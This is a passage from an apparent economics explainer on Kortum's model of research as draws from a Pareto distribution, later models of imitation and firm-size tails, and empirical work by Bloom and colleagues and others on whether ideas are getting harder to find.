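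In the model, data on individual firms can't be used to estimate α. A firm that does more research gets more patents and so sells more goods. But the goods in which it still leads are no better on average than any other firm's, because a patent that has survived for 20 years has had to beat the same competition as a new one. Expected productivity growth is therefore the same for every firm, however much research it does. Estimating α requires data on the whole economy, though data on whole industries would probably work too.

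*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about the prediction that a firm's own research makes no difference, and about the patent figures that motivated the model. The study linked US patents to census records covering all private firms with employees, and found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. Sales per worker also depends on prices and equipment, so it is not quite the productivity in Kortum's model. Still, the relationship was steady over four decades, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

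The same study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly listed companies, as earlier researchers had observed, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Manufacturers' share also fell, from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s.

If patents are records in a fixed number of goods, patents per draw should fall as the stock of draws grows. Fort and colleagues' findings could still fit the model if the number of goods has increased, for example because software created new kinds of products with few past draws. They could also fit if patents have become easier to obtain, so that a patent no longer represents a record. In either case, the simple link between patents and research that Kortum started from no longer holds. Neither explanation accounts for why the growth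 rate of sales per worker stayed roughly flat while research spending in these data tripled.

### When research improves the distribution

In the working paper, a researcher in 1990 draws from the same distribution as one in 1900. Kortum left out spillovers to keep the model simple. He suggested adding them by letting successful research create general knowledge that shifts the distribution upwards. In the 1997 article, the distribution improves at a rate that depends on how much research is done.

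A simple way to represent this is to multiply the chance that a draw exceeds any high value x by K^s, where s measures the strength of the spillover. At s = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the stock of draws makes very good ideas ten times as common. Each draw made when the stock was k has a chance k^s × x^(−α) of exceeding x. Adding these chances up over all draws from the first to the K-th gives approximately

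K^(1+s) × x^(−α) / (1 + s)

The best draw therefore grows in proportion to K^((1+s)/α), and technology grows at the rate (1 + s) × n/α. With α = 3, s = 0.5 and research effort growing by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent when s = 0.

The spillover makes growth faster, but growth still fades unless research effort keeps growing. If researchers make the same number of draws every year, the stock of draws grows by a smaller percentage each year, and the growth rate falls towards zero. In the idea production function, β is now α/(1 + s), which is 2 in this example.

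An economy with α = 3 and this spillover therefore has the same long-run relationship between research and growth as one with α = 2 and no spillover. To tell them apart, one would need to know the size of individual improvements. The average logarithm of the inventive step is 1/α, with or without the spillover, so the economy with α = 2 would have larger but less frequent improvements.

A steadily improving distribution cannot sustain growth by itself because it improves more slowly than the best draw. The spillover is equivalent to raising the lowest possible draw in proportion to K^(s/α). In the example, a 64-fold increase in draws doubles the lowest possible draw but raises the best draw eightfold. The typical new idea is therefore better than before but further behind the best existing one.

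Peter Howitt's variant of the model, in the teaching note *Innovation as a search process*, removes this gap by making the floor a fixed fraction of the best draw, so every advance lifts the whole distribution by the same percentage. If the floor is always one fifth of the best draw and α = 3, a new idea has a chance of 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of beating the best, no matter how advanced the technology is. Five draws per good each year then produce a record every 25 years on average. The average record improves quality by 1/(α − 1), or 50 percent, so the expected growth rate is 2 percent a year. Growth continues at that rate as long as researchers make five draws per good each year, even if the population does not grow.

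The drawback is that ten draws a year would produce 4 percent growth forever. Jones had found no such link between the amount of research and the growth rate in the historical record. Because the growth rate depends on draws per good, Howitt's variant can avoid the problem as Young and others proposed, by letting the number of goods grow in exact proportion to the number of researchers.

In the growth model of their 2024 review, Eaton and Kortum also assume that new technology appears in proportion to the existing stock, so a constant number of researchers can sustain growth. They mention Kortum's 1997 version, which has diminishing returns, as an alternative.

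Constant research produces permanent growth only if the floor rises in exact proportion to the best draw. Suppose the floor rises by only 90 percent whenever the best draw doubles. At α = 3, the chance that a new idea is a record then falls by 14 percent with each doubling, and growth from a constant number of researchers slowly fades. β is about 0.22 in this case, compared with 3 for a fixed distribution and 0 for Howitt's distribution.

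## 1998 to 2014: where a Pareto tail could come from

Kortum proved that steady growth in his model requires a Pareto tail, but he gave no reason why ideas should have one. Economists already knew of a process that produces Pareto tails, but that process is itself a form of steady growth, so using it to explain the tail would be circular.

### Random growth and the size of cities

In *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999), Gabaix set out to explain why city sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent close to 1. The estimated exponent was 1.005 for the 135 largest American metropolitan areas in 1991. His explanation requires only that large and small cities have the same average percentage growth rate and the same variability around it, a pattern economists call Gibrat's law.

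Gabaix illustrates this with cities that either double or halve in each period, measured relative to the total urban population. The average relative size stays constant if a city doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. Suppose 2,000 cities have 50,000 people, 1,000 have 100,000 and 500 have 200,000. In the next period, all 1,000 cities in the middle group leave it. A third of the smaller cities, about 667, double to 100,000, and two thirds of the larger ones, about 333, halve to 100,000, so the middle group again has 1,000 cities. The same holds at every size, so a distribution in which each doubling of size halves the number of cities stays the same from one period to the next. This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

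Gabaix also adds a minimum size, which stops small cities from shrinking towards nothing. Without it, the logarithm of a city's size would be the sum of more and more random steps, so it would follow a bell curve that keeps getting wider. City sizes would then be lognormal, with a tail thinner than a Pareto tail. If the minimum is a fraction m of the average size, the exponent settles at 1/(1 − m), which is 1.11 when m is one tenth. An exponent of 3 would require a minimum of two thirds of the average.

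So the same random growth can produce a fat tail or a thin one, depending on what happens to the smallest cities. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Eeckhout (2004), in *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, found that the sizes of all American cities in the 2000 census fit a lognormal distribution, although the largest cities alone look Pareto.

Luttmer (2007) applied similar reasoning to firms in *Selection, Growth, and the Size Distribution of Firms*. In the model, each firm's productivity improves at random, unsuccessful firms close, and new firms enter by imitating those that remain. The economy grows steadily, and firm sizes have a Pareto tail.

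Using these results to justify Kortum's assumption would be circular, because Gabaix and Luttmer derive a Pareto distribution from steady random growth, and steady growth is what Kortum uses the Pareto distribution to explain. Their results also describe cities and firms that have been growing for years, whereas Kortum's distribution covers ideas that nobody has tried yet. Random growth could explain a Pareto tail in new ideas only if people got new ideas from techniques already in use.

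### What else a Pareto tail would explain

Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, approached the question from the other end and worked out what else would be true if ideas were Pareto draws. One consequence is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists had used for decades:

output = constant × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

With this function, 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of a percent, however much capital there already is. In competitive markets, the owners of capital then receive about a third of income and workers about two thirds, even if capital grows much faster than the workforce. The function was popular partly because these shares had seemed fairly stable, but it was not obvious why production should work this way.

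In Jones's model, each idea is a production technique described by two numbers, output per worker (a) and output per unit of capital (b). A technique uses labour and capital in fixed proportions, so output is the smaller of a × labour and b × capital. For example, a taxi firm that buys a second car gains nothing until it hires a second driver. But a firm with more capital can switch to a technique that needs more capital per worker.

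Suppose a and b are independent Pareto draws with exponents α_a and α_b, each with a minimum of 1. A technique produces more than y only if a exceeds y/labour and b exceeds y/capital. For large y, the chance of both is

(y/labour)^(−α_a) × (y/capital)^(−α_b)

Output from a random technique is therefore also Pareto, with exponent α_a + α_b. The best of K techniques produces an amount proportional to

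(K × capital^α_b × labour^α_a)^(1/(α_a + α_b))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function. If α_a = 5 and α_b = 2.5, the exponent on capital is 2.5/7.5, or one third. Jones also ran simulations in which each technique allowed some substitution between capital and labour. Across 1,000 simulated sets of about 500 ideas each, the estimated exponent on capital was 0.325.

The other consequence is that long-run technical progress is labour-augmenting, meaning that it has the same effect as adding workers. In standard growth models, people save part of their income, and in the long run capital grows as fast as output. Output per unit of capital therefore stays constant, and firms end up using techniques with an ever higher a but roughly the same b. Techniques with a very high b turn up, but they rarely have a high a too. Output per worker grows at n/α_a, where n is the growth rate of the stock of draws.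 The exponent α_b has no effect on long-run growth.

Both results counted in favour of the Pareto assumption because growth theorists needed them anyway. According to a standard theorem, an economy in which capital earns a positive share of income can grow steadily only if production is Cobb-Douglas or technical progress is labour-augmenting. Economists had usually just assumed one or the other. The single assumption that ideas are drawn from a Pareto distribution leads to both properties and to steady growth.

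Still, these results are weaker support than they first appear. Once the model has steady growth and no single technique is Cobb-Douglas, the theorem implies labour-augmenting progress, so deriving it is not a separate success for the model. Jones also gets the Cobb-Douglas function without any randomness, by assuming that firms can always trade 1 percent of a for a fixed percentage of b. If general knowledge steadily raised the lowest possible b, capital's share of income would fall towards zero.

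Capital's share may not be stable. Jones notes that it has trended for more than 20 years in some countries and industries. The share also swings widely in the simulated economy as firms accumulate capital and switch techniques, so even large movements in the data would not be strong evidence against the model.

### Copying from other people

If people get new ideas from techniques already in use, they draw from the distribution that exists in the economy. Lucas and Moll (2014) built a model on this principle in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*. In its basic version, nobody invents anything, and people become more productive only by meeting and copying others.

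A simplified version proceeds in rounds. In each round, each person observes one other person at random and copies that person's productivity if it is higher than their own. The person observed gains nothing. Suppose 1 percent of people start above some high level of productivity. After one round, a person is still below that level only if both they and the person they observed started below it, which has probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent. The share above the level has almost doubled, to 1.99 percent.

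After one round, everyone has the better of two starting productivities. After two rounds they have the best of four, because the person they observe has already met someone else. After ten rounds they have the best of 1,024. The number of draws behind each person's productivity therefore doubles every round, even though the population is constant. In Kortum's model, by contrast, the stock of draws can keep growing exponentially only if research effort does too.

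The table shows the median person's productivity for three starting distributions.

| Rounds | Draws behind each person | Pareto, α = 3 | Exponential, mean 1 | Evenly spread from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 9.99 |
| 20 | 1 million | 115 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 1,157 | 21.2 | 10.0 |

As in Kortum's model, only the Pareto tail sustains exponential growth, here a roughly tenfold gain every ten rounds.

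When meetings happen at random times instead of in rounds, the growth rate is the meeting rate divided by α. Lucas and Moll set α at 2, in line with the spread of American earnings. Growth of 2 percent a year then requires the average person to have only one meeting every 25 years. In the full model, people choose how to divide their time between producing and looking for someone to learn from. The least productive spend all their time searching, because they have little output to lose and a lot to learn. People search less than is best for society, because they ignore the benefit to those who will later copy them.

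Lasting growth now depends on a Pareto tail in the starting distribution, which Lucas and Moll explicitly assume. Taken literally, this means that for every level of productivity anyone will ever reach, someone alive at the start has already reached it, which requires an infinite population. A large finite population could still sustain growth for a long time. At α = 2, the most productive of 8 billion people would typically be about 76,000 times as productive as the median person. If median productivity grew 2 percent a year, it would take more than five centuries to reach that level. But it is hard to believe that anyone alive today knows how to produce as much as an ordinary worker will 500 years from now.

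Lucas and Moll anticipate this objection and add an outside source of new ideas. Growth then lasts if either the starting distribution or the outside source has a Pareto tail, and the fatter of the two tails sets the growth rate. If neither has one, growth dies out. New ideas can be extremely rare without slowing long-run growth, because people copy them from one another. The model therefore still needs a Pareto tail, but in the knowledge people start with rather than in the draws researchers make. If that seems implausible, the new ideas must have the Pareto tail instead.

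Perla and Tonetti (2014), in *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth*, also start from a Pareto distribution, but in their model the least productive firms drive growth by stopping production for a while to find a better technology. Suppose productivity has a minimum of 1 and α = 3, and the roughly 25 percent of firms below 1.1 each copy a randomly chosen firm above that level. Productivity then has a Pareto distribution with the same exponent and a minimum of 1.1, so the whole distribution has moved up by 10 percent and the process can start again. With a fatter tail, at α = 1.5, only 13 percent of firms would have to search for the same gain, which is why a fatter tail means faster growth in their model.

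Luttmer (2012), in *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth*, removed the need to assume a Pareto tail at the start. In his model, firms copy more productive firms, and each firm's productivity also rises and falls at random by small percentages, so some firms keep surpassing the previous best. Steady growth and a fat tail then emerge together, even if no firm is very productive at first. In the version that Lucas and Moll describe, the growth rate is the typical size of the yearly shocks times the square root of twice the meeting rate. Shocks of 10 percent and one meeting every 50 years give growth of 2 percent a year and a tail exponent of about 2.

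This is the most convincing of these explanations, because it derives the Pareto tail rather than assuming it. But it still relies on an assumption much like Kortum's, that the random shocks have the same percentage size at every level of productivity. The most advanced firm is therefore as likely to improve by 10 percent as the least advanced. If improvements at the frontier became harder to find, the shocks there would shrink and growth would slow.

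### Copying only from better firms

When firms copy at random, the most productive ones rarely meet anyone better, so large firms should grow more slowly than small ones. Chen (2026), in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms*, avoids this by assuming instead that a firm meets only firms more productive than itself. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution, every firm then has the same expected percentage gain from a meeting, because the distribution above 10 is a scaled-up copy of the distribution above 1.

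Productivity stays Pareto under this rule, but α falls as firms move up into the tail. If each firm has a 1 percent chance of a meeting each year, α falls by 1 percent a year. In Chen's full model, meetings require researchers, and a firm twice as productive needs twice as many researchers per meeting. The number of researchers is fixed, so meetings become rarer as average productivity rises. As a result, α − 1 shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and α approaches 1 without reaching it.

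Average productivity, α/(α − 1), therefore rises without limit. When α falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and then to 1.125, the average rises from 3 to 5 and then to 9. The median rises only from 1.59 to 1.74 and then to 1.85, and it never exceeds 2. Growth in this model comes almost entirely from productivity gains at the top firms, although an extended version adds general technical progress that makes ordinary firms more productive too.

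Chen finds that the tail of the firm size distribution has become fatter. The exponent α fell in the United States between 1978 and 2019, and in a panel of 33 OECD countries it fell as incomes rose between 2008 and 2017. In the American data, α − 1 shrank by about 1.9 percent a year, and output per person rose roughly in line with α/(α − 1). This match is weak evidence, because any two series that trend steadily for four decades will be closely correlated. The match also depends on how one estimates α. A method that Chen considers less reliable, based only on the employment shares of large firms, gives a decline in α − 1 of just 0.4 percent a year.

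The model also implies that a government could make output infinite immediately by directing enough research to the most productive firms. Chen removes this possibility by making the best techniques harder to copy. Growth from copying then cannot last forever, although in a simulation the distribution evolved for 400 years almost exactly as it did without this change.

Chen's rule explains why a Pareto tail might get fatter, but it doesn't create one. A thin-tailed starting distribution stays thin-tailed unless firms also draw from a fat-tailed outside source. Under the rule, though, even an exponential starting distribution would give exponential growth if firms kept meeting at a constant rate, because the average gain from a meeting would rise in proportion to average productivity. But with a fixed number of researchers and all firms searching equally often, the number of meetings would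 fall just enough to cancel the larger gains, and growth would be linear.

### What data on the value of ideas can show

Jones reviewed the direct evidence available in 2004. Dietmar Harhoff, Frederic Scherer and Katrin Vopel had studied the value of German and American patents. A Pareto distribution accurately described the most valuable patents, such as those worth more than $500,000, but a lognormal distribution fitted the full range better. Other researchers had found Pareto distributions in the number of publications per scientist and, in a small sample, the number of patents per inventor. Estimated exponents for patent values and scientific productivity were typically between 0.5 and 1.5.

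These exponents can't simply be used as α in Kortum's model, which needs an α of at least 2.8 to match the growth of American business productivity. At α = 1, growth would be nearly three times too fast, and half of all patents would at least double the quality of the good they improve. Jones used an exponent of 5 for labour-augmenting ideas in the simulations. This made the typical jump 14 percent, which Jones still considered somewhat large for a whole economy.

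The value of a patent also depends on much more than how good the idea is. In Kortum's model, the owner of a patent with an inventive step of 1.26, the median at α = 3, keeps about 21 percent of sales as profit. A step of 100 raises this to 99 percent. So if all goods have equal sales, the best patent is worth at most about five times as much as the median one when granted. The fat tail in actual patent values would have to come mainly from differences in market size, or from something else the model leaves out.

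The copying models depend on the distribution of productivity among existing firms, which is easier to observe. But economists usually infer it from firm sizes, and the conversion changes the exponent. If a firm that is 1 percent more efficient sells about 3 percent more, a firm-size exponent of 1.1 corresponds to an efficiency exponent of 3.3. A Pareto tail in firm sizes fits Kortum's model, Gabaix's random growth and both kinds of copying, so it cannot show which of them is right.

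The hardest problem is telling a Pareto tail from a lognormal one. The difference is decisive in Kortum's model, because growth from a lognormal distribution eventually fades. It matters less in later models that follow Martin Weitzman in combining existing ideas, because the number of possible draws grows much faster. If a lognormal distribution has a median of 1 and the natural logarithm of a draw has a standard deviation of 2, about 1 draw in 8 exceeds 10, 1 in 94 exceeds 100, 1 in 3,600 exceeds 1,000 and 1 in 485,000 exceeds 10,000.

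A sample of 1,000 ideas from this distribution would contain about 125 above 10 and 11 above 100, but probably none above 1,000. Over that range, the data would look much like a Pareto distribution with an exponent slightly above 1. Raising the best draw from 100 to 1,000 would take about 39 times as many draws in total, and raising it to 10,000 would take another 134 times as many. With a true Pareto tail, the multiple would be the same for each tenfold increase. Future growth depends on draws better than any found so far, which a sample of past ideas cannot include.

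## 2020 to 2025: the finding that ideas are getting harder to find

Past ideas reveal little about how common extremely good ones will be, but the sampling model is easier to check across whole fields. If researchers keep drawing from the same Pareto distribution, a field should need more and more of them to keep its technology growing at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues measured this increase in fields ranging from computer chips to cotton.

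*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* studies narrow fields to test the proposal by Young and others that researchers spread out over a growing number of products. If the proposal is right, research productivity within a single product should be constant. Jones (2023) says in *How I Work and Other Random Points* that testing this proposal was the reason for writing the paper.

### Measuring research productivity

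Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of university graduates. If a budget triples while graduate pay doubles, research effort rises by half. They count spending on equipment as if it had paid for more researchers.

For the United States as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year, halving every 13 to 14 years. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that decline, and the rise in research effort accounts for the rest.

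This result does not depend on the spending figures. In their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) show that a direct count of American researchers follows nearly the same path. Americans also use ideas from abroad, but the decline is about as large or larger when the count includes researchers in other rich countries.

### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

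The clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues treat that pace as constant from 1971 to 2014, so any change in research productivity comes from changes in research effort. They added up the research spending of more than 35 companies, using each company's share of patents in semiconductors to estimate how much of its research concerned chips. By 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Under other definitions of chip research, the multiple is between 8 and 26.

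For crops, they measured growth in the average yield per acre on American farms. They preferred this to output per farmer, which depends heavily on tractors and other machinery that seed research does not improve. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed rose 23-fold, while yield growth slowed by more than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. If the count also includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides, the factor is 12. Cotton is an exception, since on the broader count its research rose by only 70 percent and research productivity increased.

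Some crop research only stops yields from falling as pests adapt. The sampling model can't represent this work, because its best draw never gets worse.

Percentage growth makes less sense as a measure for medicine, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade. Bloom and colleagues therefore counted years of life saved. If a fifth of people die of a disease and each loses ten years of life, a 1 percent fall in its death rate saves 20 years of life per 1,000 people. They measured research effort by the number of scientific publications on the disease, or by the number reporting clinical trials.

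Years of life saved per publication fell by a factor of 8 for breast cancer and 5 for heart disease, but only 1.2 for cancer as a whole. Years saved per clinical trial fell by factors of 23, 25 and 5, respectively. But research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and fell only afterwards, which does not fit repeated sampling from a fixed distribution.

The productivity of drug research shows a similar decline. Bloom and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2014, pharmaceutical research effort rose about ninefold and approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 5. The fall had reached a factor of 11 in 2007, before approvals picked up. For most of the period the yearly number of approvals had little trend, like the patent counts that puzzled Kortum. But regulators do not require a new drug to beat every existing one, so an approval is not a record in Kortum's sense.

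The paper also covers listed companies, measuring output by growth in sales, employment or stock market value. In a sample of 469 firms with three decades of data, research effort rose almost fourfold, and sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9. Research productivity also fell in census data on manufacturers, by 7.8 percent a year if research effort is measured as spending divided by wages, or 6.0 percent if it is measured as the number of scientists.

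To estimate β, Bloom and colleagues divide the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology grew. For the American economy, β is 5.1 percent divided by about 1.65 percent, or 3.1. The last column of the table shows β assuming researchers' pay rose one percentage point a year faster than graduate earnings.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | β with faster pay growth |
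|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Productivity of the chip industry | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Agriculture, global research | 1980–2010 | −5.5% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
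| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
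| Listed firms, employment | three decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips because chip density doubled more than 20 times over the period. Each doubling cut research productivity by only 13 percent, compared with 88 percent for each doubling of technology in the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies increased chip research so quickly because it ran into diminishing returns so slowly.

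### From Pareto draws to falling research productivity

The sampling model predicts this combination of steady growth and falling research productivity. Leaving out a constant, the level of technology in Kortum's model is K^(1/α), so

growth rate of A = (1/α) × R/K = (1/α) × R × A^(−α)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = α. Dividing the growth rate by R gives research productivity:

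research productivity = 1/(αK)

Research productivity therefore halves whenever the total number of draws, K, doubles. If research effort has grown at a constant rate n for a long time, K also grows at rate n. Research productivity then falls by n a year, while technology keeps growing at n/α. The two trends are a single prediction, because research productivity is the constant growth rate divided by a rising number of draws.

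The tail exponent α does not affect how fast research productivity falls in this case. If research grows by 4 percent a year, research productivity falls by 4 percent a year whether α is 1 or 10. But α does affect how much growth the research produces, which is 4 percent a year at α = 1 and 0.4 percent at α = 10. Estimating α therefore requires both series, and a steep fall in research productivity is not a sign of a thin tail.

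Research productivity would also fall without any random sampling if researchers worked through a known list of projects from the easiest to the hardest.

### What the estimates would mean as tail exponents

If β = α, the American economy has a tail exponent of about 3.1. The median record would then improve on its predecessor by 25 percent, and doubling the total number of draws would raise the level of technology by the same amount. Kortum estimated 2.8 for private business. Both numbers come from comparing American research with American productivity growth, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

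The same reading gives absurd results for chips. At α = 0.2, the median record would multiply chip density by 32. With research effort growing by 6.8 percent a year, a record would arrive about once every 15 years. Real chips improved in much smaller and more frequent steps.

More plausibly, chip density depends on many separate technologies whose improvements multiply. Suppose there are 15, each with a tail exponent of 3. Each has a new record about once every 15 years, so there is about one record a year in total, and each record raises density by a factor of about 1.4. Density then grows by 34 percent a year, and the β for chips as a whole is 3/15, or 0.2. A low β can therefore come from combining many technologies, even if none has an especially fat tail.

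The broader estimate for cotton cannot be a tail exponent, because α must be positive. The estimates for listed firms cannot be tail exponents either, at least in Kortum's model, where a firm's expected productivity growth does not depend on its own research. Sales and employment also rise when a firm takes customers from competitors, which does not improve technology.

Even for the whole economy, β equals α only under several assumptions, including that researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, the same American data give a β, and so an α, of about 1.8 instead of 3.1.

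The distribution also has to stay fixed. If research improves it, β is lower than α, as in Kortum's 1997 article. With the spillover of s = 0.5 used earlier, a β of 3.1 would mean an α of about 4.7.

The draws must also be independent. If researchers increasingly try variants of earlier ideas, the number of distinct ideas might grow only with the square root of K, the number tried. Technology would then rise with K^(1/(2α)), so β would be twice α, and the tail exponent α would be about 1.6.

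The last condition is that each researcher makes the same number of draws every year. Better instruments and computers probably let researchers test more ideas than they could in the 1930s. If draws per researcher had risen by 2 percent a year, the stock of draws would have grown faster than measured research effort, and α would be about 4.3. The estimate of β is still useful for forecasting how much growth a given amount of research will produce, provided these other influences continue as before, but it is much weaker evidence about the distribution of ideas.

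### Where a β of 3 leads

A β of about 3 implies much slower long-run growth than the United States has had. Jones splits American growth since the 1950s into its sources, assuming that technology rises by a third of a percent for every 1 percent increase in research, which corresponds to β = 3. Of the 2 percent yearly growth in income per person, 0.7 percentage points came from better education and a larger share of people in work. Another 0.3 points came from a better allocation of people and resources, as barriers weakened that had kept women and black Americans out of many professions.

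The remaining 1 point came from research. The rising share of people doing research accounts for 0.7 points of it, and population growth for 0.3. Only population growth can continue indefinitely, because the share of people in work or in research cannot exceed 100 percent. Jones concludes that growth must eventually slow to about 0.3 percent a year unless something changes.

If the population shrinks instead, technological progress has a limit. Suppose researchers have made 1,000 draws per good and are making 30 this year, so at α = 3 technology is growing by 1 percent a year. If the number of draws per year then falls by 1 percent a year forever, all future draws add up to about 3,000. The total never exceeds 4,000, four times the current number, so technology never rises more than 59 percent above its present level, because the cube root of 4 is 1.59. Jones derives the same limit from the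 idea production function. The Pareto distribution has no upper bound, so better ideas would still exist, but people would never make enough draws to find them.

### Percentages and pay

Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on how one measures ideas. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* comment on the working paper asks why the benchmark should be percentage growth rather than the absolute amount each researcher adds.

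The absolute gain per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), so as technology improves, it falls if β is above 1 and rises if β is below 1. For the American economy, the gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 12 in absolute terms, compared with 41 in percentage terms. For corn seed, the factors were about 30 and 52. For chips, the gain per researcher fell in percentage terms but rose in absolute terms, with each researcher in 2014 adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. The results for drugs and diseases did not rely on percentages.

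In the sampling model, the chance that a new draw beats the best so far falls as 1/K, where K is the number of draws already made, whatever units are used to measure the ideas. Good ideas become harder to find in that sense, even when each one brings a larger absolute gain than the last. But researchers cannot observe this chance directly, and measured research productivity combines it with the size of the improvement.

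The other main measurement problem is researchers' pay. As more people went to university, the average graduate may have become less able. Average graduate earnings would then understate how much the pay of an equally able researcher had risen, and research effort would have grown less than it seems. Bloom and colleagues checked this by adding 1 percentage point a year to pay growth. This slows the estimated decline in research productivity for the American economy from 5.1 to 4.1 percent a year and lowers β to 2.5. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead of graduate earnings gives a decline of 4.4 percent a year and a β of 2.6.

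It is hard to imagine an error in pay growth large enough to remove the decline. The pay of an equally able researcher would have had to rise 5.1 percentage points a year faster than average graduate earnings, which compounds to a 41-fold increase relative to those earnings. Errors in measured growth would have to be just as extreme. If research effort in the 1930s produced 2 percent growth a year, 23 times as much effort should now produce 46 percent a year at constant research productivity.

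Bloom and colleagues point out that a constant error in measured growth would not change their conclusion, but it would change β. If true productivity growth had been 1 percentage point higher in every decade, research productivity would still have fallen by more than 4 percent a year, but β for the American economy would be below 2. The evidence that β is positive is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value.

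Some of the crop evidence is weaker too. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that cotton and wheat yields grew steadily for long periods while research spending was roughly constant. With a fixed distribution, constant effort should produce slowing growth. The slowdown would be gradual if many draws had already been made, so a few decades of noisy harvest data might not reveal it.

### Is it ideas or growth that has become harder?

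Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by comparing research spending with productivity growth. This measure would also fall if firms found as many good ideas as before but got less growth out of them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead.

Fort and colleagues studied separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth, using patents to measure ideas. They found that patents per dollar of research had risen. Patents that other firms cite and "breakthrough" patents also increased, which suggests that the rise does not consist only of trivial patents. They estimated that when a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, it obtained about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s.

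They take this rising response as evidence against the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but it has little bearing on Kortum's model. In that model, a firm that makes 10 percent more draws always gets 10 percent more patents, because each draw has the same 1/K chance of being a record. As K grows, every firm gets fewer patents from a given amount of research, but the percentage response does not change.

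In another, more relevant test, Fort and colleagues estimated whether the average firm's patenting had declined over time after allowing for its research spending. In Kortum's model it should have. Research spending in their data tripled, and if the stock of draws per good also tripled, a given amount of research should now yield a third as many patents. But they found a statistically significant long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the test. Like the rise in patents per dollar, this result fits the model only if the number of goods has grown or patents have become easier to get.

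The study acknowledges that patents cover only some ideas. Unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could have become harder to find.

The link between a firm's own patents and its growth held steady, so the weakness in growth must come from elsewhere. The decline, especially after 2002, was in the part of growth that is common to all firms and that patents, employment, size and age do not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest this may be because firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. If so, they disagree with Bloom and colleagues less than it seems, because Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity includes those benefits. Jones has also described the 2020 finding as "Exponential growth is getting harder to achieve," which is close to the title of Fort and colleagues' paper.

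Fort and colleagues also object to estimating a separate β for each field and period, because an equation with an adjustable exponent can match any data. They are partly right. Different fields may well have different distributions, so there is no reason to expect corn and chips to share an exponent. But each β in the table is calculated from a single pair of growth rates, which leaves no data to test the equation. A better test would estimate β in one period and use it to predict the next. The equation would fail this test for cancer research, where β would be negative before the mid-1980s and positive afterwards.

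Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a conclusion similar to that of Fort and colleagues using different data. In census records on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that productivity had become much more responsive to a firm's research, and that the return on an extra dollar of research had risen sharply. Productivity growth nevertheless stagnated. They argue that this happened because rivals' research also became more effective, so each firm's innovations became obsolete sooner.

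Faster obsolescence can cancel out higher returns because it shrinks the stock of useful research. If a firm spends $10 million a year on research and its past research loses 10 percent of its value each year, the stock eventually levels off at $100 million. If the loss is 20 percent, the stock levels off at $50 million. The return on each dollar of the stock could then double without increasing the total gain.

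This is hard to fit into Kortum's model with a fixed α. If patents become obsolete faster because better ideas arrive more often, technology should grow faster. For growth to stay flat, each record would have to be a smaller percentage improvement than before, which a Pareto distribution with a fixed α rules out. Copying, which Kortum also considered, avoids this problem because it ends an owner's advantage without any new record. The high returns that Ando and colleagues measure are also returns to the firm, and part of a firm's gain may be its rivals' loss. Firms can therefore profit more from research even if society has to do more of it for the same growth.

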